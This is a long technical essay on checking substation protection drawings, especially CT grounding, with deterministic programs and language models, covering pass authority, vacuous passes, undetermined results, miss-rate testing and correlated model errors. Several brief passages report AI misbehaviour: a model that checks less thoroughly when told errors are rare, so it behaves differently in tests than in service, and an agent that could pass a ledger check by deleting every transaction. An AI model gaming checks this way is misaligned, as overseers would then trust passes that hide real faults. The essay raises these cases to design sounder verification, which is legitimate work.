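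A utility can arrange the work so that a model's omissions lead to extra review instead of false passes. *An LLM-Orchestrated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Verifying Diagnostic Signal Reachability in Electronic Systems* (Jaradat, Ghali and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether fault signals on server circuit boards reach a controller that monitors them. The program takes the connections from the design software's netlist. A language model adds what the netlist lacks, such as that a certain chip measures and reports a voltage. The program clears a signal only if it finds a complete path to a controller, which it stores as a witness, and every other signal goes to an engineer.

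On five production boards, engineers had judged 369 of 421 signals monitored and 52 unmonitored. The program cleared 330 signals and sent 91 to review, including all 52 unmonitored ones. With only 52 unmonitored signals in the test, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 5.8%.

The researchers also ran three language models five times each on one of the boards. On average, the program recognised 72% to 84% of the monitored signals, depending on the model, and no run produced a false pass. When a model described fewer devices, this only left more signals for the engineers, but a wrong description of a device could still add a connection that does not exist, so a reviewer has to check each connection in the path.

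This protection applies only partly to CT grounding, where a pass also requires that no path leads to a second ground. The program can reduce the risk of missing such a path by ignoring doubtful connections when looking for the required ground and including them when looking for a second one. It still cannot find a wire that extraction missed completely.

### A model that may only add findings

Under this division, a drawing's status does not change when a model finds nothing wrong, and a program or an engineer still has to pass the drawing. The circuit-board system of Dumont and colleagues posts its findings as comments in the engineers' design review. Each comment links to the manufacturer's datasheet and highlights the relevant part of the schematic, so an engineer can check the finding without repeating the whole review.

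A utility may also want a model to dismiss false alarms from the program's reports. That would save time, but dismissing a real violation has the same effect as a false pass. A model that isn't allowed to clear drawings can attach its reasons for doubting a report, but an engineer should close the report.

### Two routes that must agree

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using several of the best models therefore protects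 less against errors than their individual scores suggest.

Disagreement between models is more useful, because at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so all of them could have agreed on a wrong answer at most 1.6% of the time. If an expert had settled every question on which the models differed, few errors would have remained, but the expert might have had many questions to settle. The percentages may be quite different for drawings.

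A utility can also compare two versions of a rule before it runs either. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into logical conditions. A solver, a program that searches for inputs that satisfy a formula, then looked for cases where two versions gave different results. A model rewrote selected cases as short scenarios for a legal expert to judge.

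Versions with similar structures still disagreed on many cases. For one provision of the EU's AI Act, the models split evenly on whether it prohibits a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Legal commentators are divided on the same point, so the models' disagreement showed where the text needed interpretation.

For CT grounding, one version of the rule might count grounds for each set of CTs and another for each connected circuit. Comparing their results would show that they disagree on a bus scheme in which several sets correctly share one ground, and an engineer could choose the right version before either was used to clear a drawing. The comparison would not reveal a mistake that both versions shared.

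### Chen and Cheng's architecture

If an engineer decides every case, the checker saves little work beyond collecting the evidence. Reviewing only disputed cases saves more time, but the engineer never sees a false pass that raises no dispute. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings*, suggest sampling low-risk tasks that have already been validated and requiring an engineer's approval for high-risk or low-confidence ones.

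Their architecture, published in August 2026, has three layers. The Perception layer reads the drawing and records each item with its location, unit and uncertainty, but may not decide whether the drawing complies. The Cognition layer compares these items with a collection of requirements that records the edition of each standard. In this layer, a language model may search for relevant clauses, propose a formal version of a rule and draft explanations. Before a rule is used, someone must verify its source and units, test it on boundary cases and get an expert's approval. A separate deterministic program then runs the rule.

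The Collaboration layer collects the findings and any conflicts between them. A majority vote cannot settle a safety-critical conflict, and only an authorised engineer may release a consequential finding. Chen and Cheng also warn that agreement between AI agents is not independent confirmation if the agents share a model, prompt or source of evidence.

If the evidence is incomplete, the system returns one of several named "safe states" instead of a pass or a fail. Each is more specific than a general "undetermined" because it indicates what has to happen next. The table applies these states to a CT circuit.

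| State | When it applies | Example for a CT circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Needs recognition review | A symbol or text is unclear | A plain circle may be a terminal |
| Needs evidence | Required evidence is missing | The yard cabinet's wiring diagram is missing |
| Needs rule review | The rule is missing, outdated or unapproved | Nobody has compared the rule with the new IEEE edition |
| Needs context | Revision records or engineering context are missing | The records do not show whether the CT is in use |
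| Contested | Findings or requirements conflict | The program counts one ground, but a model reports two |
| Needs human release | A finding awaits the authorised engineer | The program has traced a path between two grounds |
| Abstained | Something required remains unavailable | The utility cannot find the missing diagram |

Chen and Cheng worked through five limited cases, using values that people had transcribed by hand, but have not tested a complete system. In one case, a hole measured 55.070 to 55.090 and its pin 54.992 to 55.000. Subtraction gives a clearance of 0.070 to 0.098, which matched the drawing. When they changed the stated maximum to 0.099, it no longer matched the calculation, and the case went to human release. In another case, the visible part of a parts list skipped from 62 to 60. The numbering policy and revision history were missing, so the result was "needs context"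 rather than an error.

The cases show how the states would work, but not how often such a system would misread a drawing or pass a faulty one.

### A power-equipment system in China

*图纸设计与审核从“人工”到“自动”，设计迭代周期大幅缩短* (Shanghai's economy and informatization commission, 上海经信委, 2026) describes a system already in use. A research institute of the China Electric Equipment Group led the project. A large language model translates written design rules into a domain-specific language, a small formal language made for one kind of task. A rule engine applies these rules to values extracted from the drawing to decide whether the design complies. It also checks whether the drawings of the main equipment and the secondary circuits match. People then review and correct the results.

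The rule engine relies on models for both the rules and the data. One model classifies the shapes on the drawing, and another finds tables and works out how the components are connected. The system can also create secondary drawings for switchgear by extracting the component list from the main drawing and finding similar past designs. If it misread that list and reused it for the compliance check, the new drawing could contain the error and still pass.

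Two manufacturers, Shandong Electrical Engineering and Equipment Group and Henan Pinggao Electric, have tried the system. Its developer reports that drawing time fell by more than 50% and review time fell from days to hours. These figures measure speed, so they don't establish whether the faster reviews miss more or fewer faults.

### Checking rules that a model has written

A rule engine applies a wrong rule as consistently as a correct one, so someone has to check that each rule was translated correctly. A second model may not be enough for this check. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tested models as judges of translations from English into formal logic. On one set of texts, judges from the Mistral and Phi model families accepted 97.8% and 96.2% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the incorrect ones. A stronger model might do better, but a utility would have to test it on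 rules with known mistakes.

Software can catch some translation errors without judging meaning. Of 3,000 translations in that set, 1,288 were not valid logical formulas, so a parser could have rejected them. The remaining errors were in formulas that looked valid.

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a stricter process for European train-control data. Claude drafts the rules and a solver runs them. An engineer who did not design the rule has to compare it with the original clause and reject it if it covers too much or too little. One of Claude's faulty drafts confused positions along a single track segment with positions on the whole line.

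The process has had only a limited test. On a dataset with deliberate faults, 28 of 42 rules passed, seven each failed because of a planted fault, and seven had no relevant data to check. Lecomte and Germain also report that a railway simulator rejected a scenario Claude had written, but it did so because a digital fingerprint was missing, which shows little about whether it would catch a wrong distance or speed. They have not yet published how many drafts the human reviewers rejected.

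### The case for wider model authority

Many requirements have never become executable rules. Lecomte and Germain found that their track data was sufficient to check only 43 of 147 railway rules, and they had formalised 22 of those. A model could check the remaining requirements without anyone having to write more rules.

Most of the excluded railway rules required information missing from the track data, such as how the equipment on the train would respond. A model given only the same data could not check those rules either, but it could help by finding the missing information in other documents. To report an unexpected defect, the model would need permission to add findings, but not permission to clear the drawing.

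When a drawing is a scan, a model has to read the symbols and wires, but it is still useful to have the model produce a graph and let a program apply the rule. The utility can then compare the graph with the terminal schedule and the parts list before it accepts a pass, which it cannot do if the model gives only a verdict. Scans do provide a better argument for a direct verdict, because the program cannot correct the model's reading.

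Models are also improving quickly. On a difficult set of 20 insurance scenarios, Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 matched their rule engine's perfect score, while three other model configurations failed the same scenario. GPT-6 Astra's results on construction drawings suggest that limits based on the older substation tests could soon be too strict. A utility should therefore review which verdicts each model may give when it has new results, rather than set permanent limits.

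Rules cost money to maintain, as the early building-code checkers showed. Lecomte and Germain respond that many projects share the one-time cost of writing a standard rule. Language models have also made drafting rules cheaper. Having a model give verdicts directly would not remove the maintenance work, because the model would still need the current edition of each standard and the utility's exceptions.

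### The case against

A model's pass gives an engineer little to check, because its list of grounds may omit any the model missed. Human reviewers also miss things, and a program gives false passes when its graph is incomplete. But a program's list of nodes and connections shows what it examined, while a model can write a similar list without examining everything on it.

Mistakes are also easier to correct with a program. Once an engineer finds an error in a rule, the utility can fix the rule and rerun it on every stored graph. In NERC's transformer case, a program could have repeated the check for the three transformers that nobody went back to, if the fault was visible in their drawings. A model might give different answers on a second run, or the provider might have withdrawn the version that the utility used. But until someone notices a wrong rule, a program repeats the same mistake on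 every drawing, whereas a model may catch some of the faults.

The evidence so far supports letting current models report violations on substation drawings, but not letting them pass CT circuits on their own. The available tests on such drawings used much older models. If a utility found that a model held at one version missed fewer faults on the utility's drawings than the program did, the case for letting only the program pass these circuits would be much weaker.

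### Assigning authority for five rules

The table assumes that the utility has the CAD files, has joined all the sheets and has approved the program's rules. If only scans are available, an engineer should confirm each pass verdict. These assignments do not change who is legally responsible for signing the design.

| Rule | Who may report a violation | Who may give a pass | When the result is "undetermined" |
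|---|---|---|---|
| No terminal number is missing or repeated | Program or model | Program, after comparing the labels with the terminal schedule | A label is unreadable or the lists do not match |
| Each CT secondary circuit has exactly one ground | Program or model, showing the grounds it found | Program, if it has accounted for every wire end and sheet reference | A connection is doubtful or a sheet is missing |
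| The ground is in the required place | Program or model | Program, if the records show which edition applies and whether the CT is in use | Either fact is missing |
| The CT ratio matches the relay settings | Program or model | Program, if the drawing and settings belong to the same revision | The settings are missing or the revisions differ |
| A circuit may go without a ground | Program or model, by flagging the missing ground | Engineer only | Nobody has confirmed who can reach the live parts |

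## How a faulty drawing can receive a clean result

If one of a circuit's two grounds is lost from the data before the verifier runs, the verifier counts one ground, applies the rule correctly and returns "compliant". If nothing in the report prompts an engineer to recheck the drawing, the result is a silent false pass. The ground can be lost at any stage, and the summary can still omit a problem that was correctly detected.

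### One circuit with two grounds

In an invented example, a CT secondary circuit runs from a yard cabinet on sheet 14 to a relay panel on sheet 12, where it is properly grounded. In the yard cabinet, the ground wire for a cable's metal shield crosses the circuit's return wire. Grounding the shield is normal, but the drafter has put a dot where the two wires cross. The dot connects them, so the circuit has a second ground and breaks the rule allowing only one.

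| What went wrong | What the verifier receives | Grounds counted | Trace left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | 2 | None needed |
| Nobody loaded sheet 14 | The circuit as far as the edge of sheet 12 | 1 | A sheet reference with no match |
| Extraction read the dot as a plain crossing | The whole circuit, without its link to the yard ground | 1 | A dot that matches no junction in the graph |
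| The selected region covers only the relay panel | Part of a correct graph | 1 | A wire that leads out of the region |

The misread dot is the hardest of the three errors to notice because the resulting graph looks like one from a normal drawing. Both ground symbols connect to something, every wire end is attached, and the terminals match the schedule. Reconciling the extracted data with the drawing reveals the error only if the program also accounts for every dot. The verifier's arithmetic is correct in all three cases, so a better verifier would give the same result.

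### Sheets, symbols and regions

A missing sheet usually leaves an unmatched reference on another sheet, but an outdated revision may leave no trace. If the drafter added the dot in revision C and the program loaded revision B, all the references match and the older drawing does comply. Only a comparison with the utility's drawing index would show the problem. The program should read the sheet number and revision from each title block, since a file name may be out of date. It should withhold a pass from any circuit on a sheet that doesn't match the index.

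Missed symbols are especially hard to detect when a program uses the same list to search for objects and to check them. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes such a failure in a program meant to catch invented legal citations. It read a file of known law reports, built a search pattern from their abbreviations and checked every citation that matched. A citation to an invented case in a series missing from the file never matched the pattern, so the program found no citations to check and passed the document.

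A drawing checker that searches only for the ground symbols in the utility's current library has the same weakness. If a contractor used an older symbol, the checker skips it rather than misclassifying it. The symbol would still be among the shapes left over after extraction, and the program should not pass a circuit that touches any leftover shape.

The verifier can also receive too small a region of the graph. In the system by Ma and colleagues, the model selects the region by matching keywords in the rule with node types and attributes. It could therefore leave out a ground whose node has an unexpected type, even if the ground was extracted correctly.

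A program can check whether the region contains the whole circuit before it counts anything. It looks for wires that lead from a node inside the region to one outside, ignoring connections through station earth. In the example, the return wire runs from the relay panel to the yard cabinet, which is outside the region, so the result should be "undetermined".

### A rule that is wrong or out of date

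Even if the graph is perfect, the program may check the wrong requirement. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) studies AI-written programs that come with a machine-checked proof. One example is a program that should return the largest number in a list, but its formal specification requires only that the result be zero or more. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, and the verifier accepts it.

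A grounding rule might mistakenly require "at least one ground" instead of "exactly one". Every circuit with two grounds would then pass. A few small test drawings with known answers would expose the mistake if two of them were identical except for a second ground. The utility should rerun these tests whenever someone changes the rule.

A model that drafts a rule should not see the drawing that the rule will check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested whether models could write correct specifications for programs that contained mistakes. Some specifications accepted the faulty program, usually because the program had misled the model rather than because the specification was too weak. A model that drafts a grounding rule while looking at a circuit with two grounds might likewise write a rule that allows two.

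Test drawings do little to catch an outdated rule, because their expected answers may be just as old. If a utility now requires the ground in the relay panel but its program still applies the 1983 edition of the IEEE guide, a new circuit grounded in the yard will pass. Chen and Cheng assign a curator to record which edition replaces which and to send outdated rules for review. A program can enforce this review by withholding passes under any rule from a replaced edition until an engineer confirms that the requirement is unchanged.

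### Passes with nothing to check

In logic, a statement about every member of a group is true if the group is empty. "Every CT secondary circuit has exactly one ground" is therefore true of a drawing with no CT circuits. A program that checks each circuit and reports violations would find no circuits, report no violations and pass the drawing. This vacuous pass is harmless if the drawing has no CTs, but it is a false pass if extraction missed them or if the program searched for the label "CT" and the drafter used another abbreviation.

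Researchers first studied vacuous passes in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a design meets its requirements. A typical requirement for a chip is that an acknowledgement follows every request, and a chip that never sends a request satisfies this vacuously. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997) reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the description of the chip's surroundings.

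Their method changes part of the requirement and runs the proof again. If the verifier can also prove that every request is followed by something impossible, no request ever occurs. Commercial tools now include such checks. According to *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026), Cadence's JasperGold lists vacuous and non-vacuous proofs separately. A proof can be vacuous because signal names don't match the design, much like the mismatched CT label.

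*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) applies a similar test to mathematics that AI models have translated into formal language. The program replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the theorem's assumptions probably contradict each other, and the program changes its status from "verified" to "unverified". An error in a statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals prompted the researchers to add this check. The formal statement had seemed faithful when translated back into ordinary language, but two of its assumptions could not both be true. An engineer who approves a formal rule by reading a plain-English version could miss the same kind of error.

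Vacuous checks are also common in recent AI systems. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 in a catalogue of 69 automated tasks, all in code that had passed review and shipped. One checked a set of accounts by confirming that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an AI agent could pass the check by deleting all the transactions. Reviewers missed the problem because each condition is correct on its own.

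Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing method for generating verified code and ran it on a standard set of programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of the accepted ones stated no condition that the program's output had to meet. The proofs still covered other properties, such as that the program eventually stops. The acceptance rate alone was therefore almost no evidence that the programs did what the user had asked.

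A utility can run the substitution test on its own rules by changing "exactly one ground" to "exactly seven grounds" and rechecking the same graph. If the drawing still passes, the program examined no circuits. But if extraction found only nine of ten circuits, the altered rule fails on those nine, and the test doesn't show that the tenth is missing. To detect a pass that covers only some of the objects, the program needs to know how many to expect.

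### Errors and warnings that disappear

A checker usually consists of several programs that run one after another. If the verifier crashes on a damaged file before it writes any results, the reporting program finds an empty list of violations. A compliant drawing produces the same empty list, so the report reads "no violations".

Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar confusion in their own system. A missing setting had prevented an AI agent from starting, so it never tried its task, but it was logged as having used up its four attempts and failed.

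The remedy is to have the verifier write a closing record with the number of circuits it processed. If that record is missing, the reporting program should return "error". The tool that Bhardwaj and colleagues use to inspect their logs likewise signals a failure whenever it cannot complete a check, even if it has found nothing wrong.

A plain-language summary of the results can also omit a warning. The system by Ma and colleagues stores its results as structured data and adds a summary of this kind. If a language model writes such a summary, 40 passes and one undetermined result could become "grounding complies throughout". Ordinary code should therefore write the totals and list every result other than a pass, and a model may add explanations below them. In Chen and Cheng's design, a coordinator blocks incomplete reports, and the authorised engineer may release only findings in the approved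 structured record.

### More results than pass and fail

A program that can report only pass or fail has to record a crash, a missing sheet or a rule that hasn't been written yet as one of the two. Recording them all as failures would make the real violations hard to find, but if the program recorded them as passes, a drawing could get a clean result without being fully checked.

A useful model for drawing checks is the format that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for checking whether computers are securely configured. *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2*, by Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), defines nine results and requires a recorded result for every rule selected for a run. The table applies the nine results to drawings.

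| XCCDF result | Example in a drawing check |
|---|---|
| Pass | The circuit has one ground, and the program has accounted for every wire |
| Fail | The program traced a path between two grounds |
| Error | The program crashed, or could not open a file it needed |
| Unknown | The reporting program could not interpret the verifier's output |
| Not applicable | The equipment list confirms that the station has no CTs of this type |
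| Not checked | Nobody has written a program for this rule |
| Not selected | The engineer left the rule out of this run |
| Informational | The program lists the CT ratios without judging them |
| Fixed | The circuit failed, and the drafter has since corrected it |

XCCDF has no separate result for a check that ran properly on incomplete evidence. A drawing checker should add an "undetermined" result for this case, because errors need to go to whoever maintains the software, while undetermined results need to go to someone who can find the missing sheet or read the unclear symbol.

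XCCDF's table for combining two results would be risky to use for drawings because it turns a pass and a "not checked" into a pass. If a utility applied the grounding rule to 42 circuits and combined the results this way, 41 passes and one unchecked circuit would count as a pass for the rule. If that circuit had instead returned an error or an unknown result, the rule would not pass.

The default score has the same gap, because it leaves out rules marked "not checked" or "not applicable". If one rule passes and nobody has checked the other nine, the score is 100. A small configuration mistake can have this effect. In a NIST example, the settings specify a version of a check that does not exist. The rule has no default version either, so it returns "not checked" and does not count toward the score.

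Leaving such rules out may be reasonable for security checklists, which can include requirements that no program can test. But a protection drawing with an unchecked circuit should not receive an overall pass until an engineer has dealt with that circuit. "Not applicable" should also require evidence, such as an equipment list, because a program that missed every CT would otherwise return that result.

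### Counting what each rule examined

Ma and colleagues define an output that gives one result for each rule and does not record how many circuits the program examined. A more useful entry would be "CT grounding: 126 CTs expected, 123 found in 41 circuits; 39 circuits pass, 1 fails, 1 undetermined; 3 CTs not checked". The program should also name the three missing CTs so that someone can look for them. It has to count CTs as well as circuits because several sets of CTs can correctly share one circuit.

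The expected number has to come from outside the extracted data. If the program took it from its own graph, it would report that it had examined 123 CTs out of 123. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this kind of mistake "self-attestation", meaning that the thing under examination supplies the value used to judge it. For CTs, the utility can use the equipment list. Where no list exists, as for individual wires, it can compare the count with the previous revision's. If a small change to a drawing reduces the wire count from 310 to 190, extraction has probably failed.

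Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn that setting the expected number too high leads a checker to reject correct drawings. For example, an equipment list may still include a CT that a crew removed years ago. The program should then return "undetermined" until someone corrects the list, because a mismatch between the list and the drawing does not show that the drawing breaks a rule.

Missing data of any kind should have the same effect. A simple way to do this is to mark every circuit "not checked" at the start of a run. The program changes the mark to "pass" only after it has finished the check and accounted for every wire and sheet reference. If it stops early, the remaining circuits stay marked "not checked". If the program instead starts every circuit at "pass" and changes the mark only when it finds a fault, every crash or omission produces a clean result.

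### A known fault in every batch

Object counts do not show whether the rule still works. A utility can test this by adding to each batch a copy of a drawing known to contain a second ground. If the final report doesn't flag the fault, the utility holds back all the results from that batch until it finds out why.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used the same kind of safeguard in an experiment that compared predicted and observed numbers of attempts. If the software had run nothing, both numbers would have been zero and matched. So their program first ran one case that should succeed and one that should fail, and reported results only if both came out as expected. A utility can do the same by pairing the faulty drawing with a correct version, which also reveals whether the checker has started rejecting everything.

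The test drawing has to go through the whole process, from the original file to the final summary, because a fault added directly to the graph would leave extraction untested. It also needs a reserved number that keeps it out of the construction package, so that no crew builds from it.

Someone has to confirm that the planted fault breaks the rule. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) planted faults in seven chip designs to test checks written by an AI model. The checks caught between 90% and 100% of the valid faults in six designs, but only 36.8% in the seventh, a memory controller. Some of the faults in that controller changed its internal timing but had no visible effect during the period the proof covered, so missing them did not necessarily mean a check was weak. Similarly, an extra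 ground symbol on a cable shield would not violate the CT grounding rule.

The utility should also test the checks with different kinds of defects. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, none of 209 planted defects got through. When they planted a new kind of defect without changing the checks, 23.3% got through.

Planting one fault per batch is best at detecting a complete breakdown, such as a crashed verifier or a rule that no longer finds any circuits. It is much less sensitive to a gradual decline. If the checker began to miss one fault in five, the planted fault would reveal the change in only one batch out of five on average. It also cannot show that a sheet is missing from another set of drawings. Estimating how often the checker misses faults takes many more planted faults.

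### The cost of too many undetermined results

Strict rules about missing data can send much of the work back to the engineer. Suppose a typical circuit has ten connections and extraction marks 2% of all connections as doubtful. If the doubts are independent, 18% of circuits contain at least one. If extraction marks 5% as doubtful, the share rises to 40%. In a station with 200 circuits, the engineer would then have to trace 80 by hand and might reasonably doubt that the checker is useful.

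*Beyond LLM Judge* accepts this kind of drawback and makes its checks deliberately strict, on the view that flagging a correct statement is better than missing a wrong one. But people may stop paying attention to warnings that rarely matter. In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, Ben-David and Kupferman note that users find some reports of vacuous passes highly informative and others meaningless. Chen and Cheng recommend measuring review workload and alert fatigue along with technical accuracy.

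Grouping the results by cause can save much of this work. If one missing sheet leaves 30 circuits undetermined, the report should list the sheet once, with the circuits it affects. Someone can then load the sheet and rerun the check without looking at each circuit.

The program can also ignore doubts that could not change the verdict. It can search for grounds both without the doubtful connections and with them, which already helps to catch a second ground, and compare the two counts. If the program has found every possible connection, the true count must lie between these two, because adding a connection can extend a circuit but never shrink it.

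| Grounds without doubtful connections | Grounds with doubtful connections | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Pass |
| 2 or more | 2 or more | Fail |
| 0 | 0 | Fail |
| 0 | 1 or more | Undetermined |
| 1 | 2 or more | Undetermined |

A doubtful wire to a relay input with no ground of its own would no longer need a review, because the count is one whether or not the wire is connected. In the two-sheet example, marking the unclear dot as a doubtful connection would give counts of one and two. The engineer would then only need to check one crossing on sheet 14 instead of tracing a whole circuit.

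## Measuring the miss rate before and during use

To find out how often a checker misses faults, a utility needs to give it an acceptance test on a large set of drawings with known answers before anyone relies on its passes.

### What to count

The unit to count is a rule application, meaning one rule applied to one circuit. The miss rate is the share of violations that the checker passes or omits from its report. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant circuits that it reports as violations. Vendors may quote the share of passes that are correct, but that figure depends on how often drafters break the rules as well as on the checker.

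Suppose a utility runs 10,000 rule checks and 2% of them involve a violation. Suppose also that the checker misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant circuits.

| | Reported | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Compliant circuits | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

About 99.9% of the passes are correct, but 10 faulty circuits still pass. A program that passed every circuit without reading it would be right 98% of the time, because 98% of the circuits comply. Only 190 of the 680 reports, or 28%, concern a real fault.

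Undetermined results should have a separate column, because a checker that returned "undetermined" for everything would have no misses and no false alarms but would save no work. If a checker reports 85 of 100 known faults, passes 5 and leaves 10 undetermined, its miss rate is 5%, and the 10 undetermined faults go to an engineer. A known fault should count as found only if the checker identifies that fault. For example, if a drawing has a second ground and the checker flags only a terminal label, it has missed the second ground.

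### Building the test set

The set needs defects for every rule, and they have to be hard enough to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI review systems. The errors in his first version were so basic that the models found them too easily for the test to be useful. He then deleted passages as well as altering them. In the final version, the best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions.

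Errors on a protection drawing can include omissions, such as a missing neutral, ground or terminal number. A test that seeds only visible mistakes, like an extra ground symbol, would probably make the checker look better than it is.

Defects of the same type should also vary in how easy they are to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with errors of graded severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Nearly all the systems found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, and even the strongest found only 57% to 73% of the subtlest. For the grounding rule, an easy defect to spot is a second ground symbol beside the first, while a harder one is a stray junction dot on another sheet.

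Planted errors may still differ from the ones people make, which Litvak considers the most important limitation of his test. A utility can partly avoid this problem by testing on its old revisions and marked-up prints. If a reviewer once caught a reversed CT, the revision before the correction contains a real error with a known answer. Old revisions supply only the errors that somebody noticed, so the utility needs planted errors as well.

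Seeding drawings with errors can leave clues. If an engineer adds a second ground to each test circuit and always draws it with a newer symbol than the rest of the sheet uses, a model may react to the odd symbol instead of tracing the circuit. The engineer can remove that clue by using the same tools to make a harmless edit to the compliant drawings.

The compliant drawings should include correct but unusual circuits, such as a bus scheme with one shared ground or relays in series, because a crude rule is most likely to reject these. Real drawings may also contain unknown faults, so an engineer has to examine each reported violation before counting it as a false alarm. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested an AI checker on published research papers, shows why a utility has to measure both false alarms and missed faults. Researchers examined 316 reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 83%,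 but when they planted 90 mistakes, the checker found only 60% of them.

The test set should have the same mix of drawing styles and ages as the drawings the checker will see in service. Suppose a checker misses 2% of faults on CAD files and 20% on scans. A test set with one scan in ten gives a miss rate of 3.8%, but if half the utility's drawings are scans, the rate in service will be 11%. Reporting the miss rate separately for each style avoids this problem and shows which styles an engineer should keep reviewing in full.

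The developer must not have seen the test cases. The utility should hold back whole projects rather than single sheets, because sheets from the same project share a drafter, template and symbols. Preferably, some of these projects should come from contractors whose work the developer has never had. The utility should give the developer only the totals from the test results. If the developer learns which faults the checker missed and fixes those, the next test on the same drawings will show whether the fixes worked, not how often the checker misses faults in new drawings. With only 12 drawings, Tan and colleagues could hardly use separate drawings for tuning and testing.

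An AI model that decides how much to check may behave differently in a test than in service. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that had either no error or one wrong figure. The prompt stated how common errors were, and the model looked up more figures when the stated rate was higher. Reviews with one lookup caught about a third of the errors, while reviews with nine, enough to cover every line, caught them all. If half of the test drawings are faulty, the utility should therefore not tell the model this. It should submit each drawing separately, with the same prompt as in service.

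### How many defects are enough

If a checker's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n independent defects is (1 - p)ⁿ. With 60 defects and a miss rate of 4.9%, that chance is about 5%. So if a checker catches all 60, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 4.9% at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of defects.

The number of defects rises steeply as the target falls, and each miss raises it further:

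| To show a miss rate below | With no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 defects | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The utility should choose the number of defects before the test starts. If it adds more after each miss until the result looks good enough, the table no longer applies.

Small tests leave a wide range of possible miss rates. In the trial that ComNews reported, GPT-6 Astra found 13 of 14 known defects, or 93%. The 95% interval for its detection rate runs from roughly 66% to 99.8%, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 34%.

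These calculations assume that each defect is independent evidence. The roughly 900 drawings of Ma and colleagues are altered copies of 60 base cases. If a checker found the fault in all 900, the formula would put the miss rate below 0.33%. But a checker that can follow a circuit in one copy will usually follow it in the others, so the 900 drawings may provide little more evidence than 60 independent cases, which gives the 4.9% limit again.

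Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of drawings by 1 + (m - 1)ρ, where m is the number of copies of each case and ρ is the correlation between results on copies of the same case. With 15 copies and a correlation of 0.5, the 900 drawings give about as much information as 112 independent ones, and the limit is 2.6%. The copies can still show whether rotating a drawing changes the verdict.

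Several defects on one drawing, or several drawings from one project, cause a milder form of the same problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* deals with it by drawing whole papers at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the detection rate from all the errors in those papers. The spread of the results over 2,000 repetitions gives the interval. A utility could resample whole projects in the same way. The method fails if the checker missed nothing, because every resample will also have no misses. In that case, the cautious choice is to use the number of projects in the formula instead of the number of defects.

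Pooling results across rules can also hide a weakness. If a checker catches all 60 test defects for each of five rules, the combined 300 catches support a miss rate below 1% for that mix, but the upper limit for any single rule is still 4.9%. And if a test has ten types of defect in equal numbers, a checker that never finds an open circuit can still score 90%.

### When two checkers miss the same faults

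A second checker lowers the miss rate less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. But if the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% of faults get past both, which is five times as many false passes as a utility would expect if it assumed independence.

The available evidence on AI models is closer to the 5% case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two written answers where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

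If two checkers each miss a share q of faults and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share missed by both is q² + ρq(1 - q). For q = 10%, a correlation of 0.44 gives the 5% in the example. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. Choosing the second model from another provider therefore added almost no independence. For the three models named above, the correlation was 0.56, at which both checkers would miss the same 6% of faults.

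When a leading model was paired with a small open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. This was partly because the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they made many errors that the leading models did not. A weak model can add independent evidence, but it would also produce many more false alarms for the engineers.

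Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

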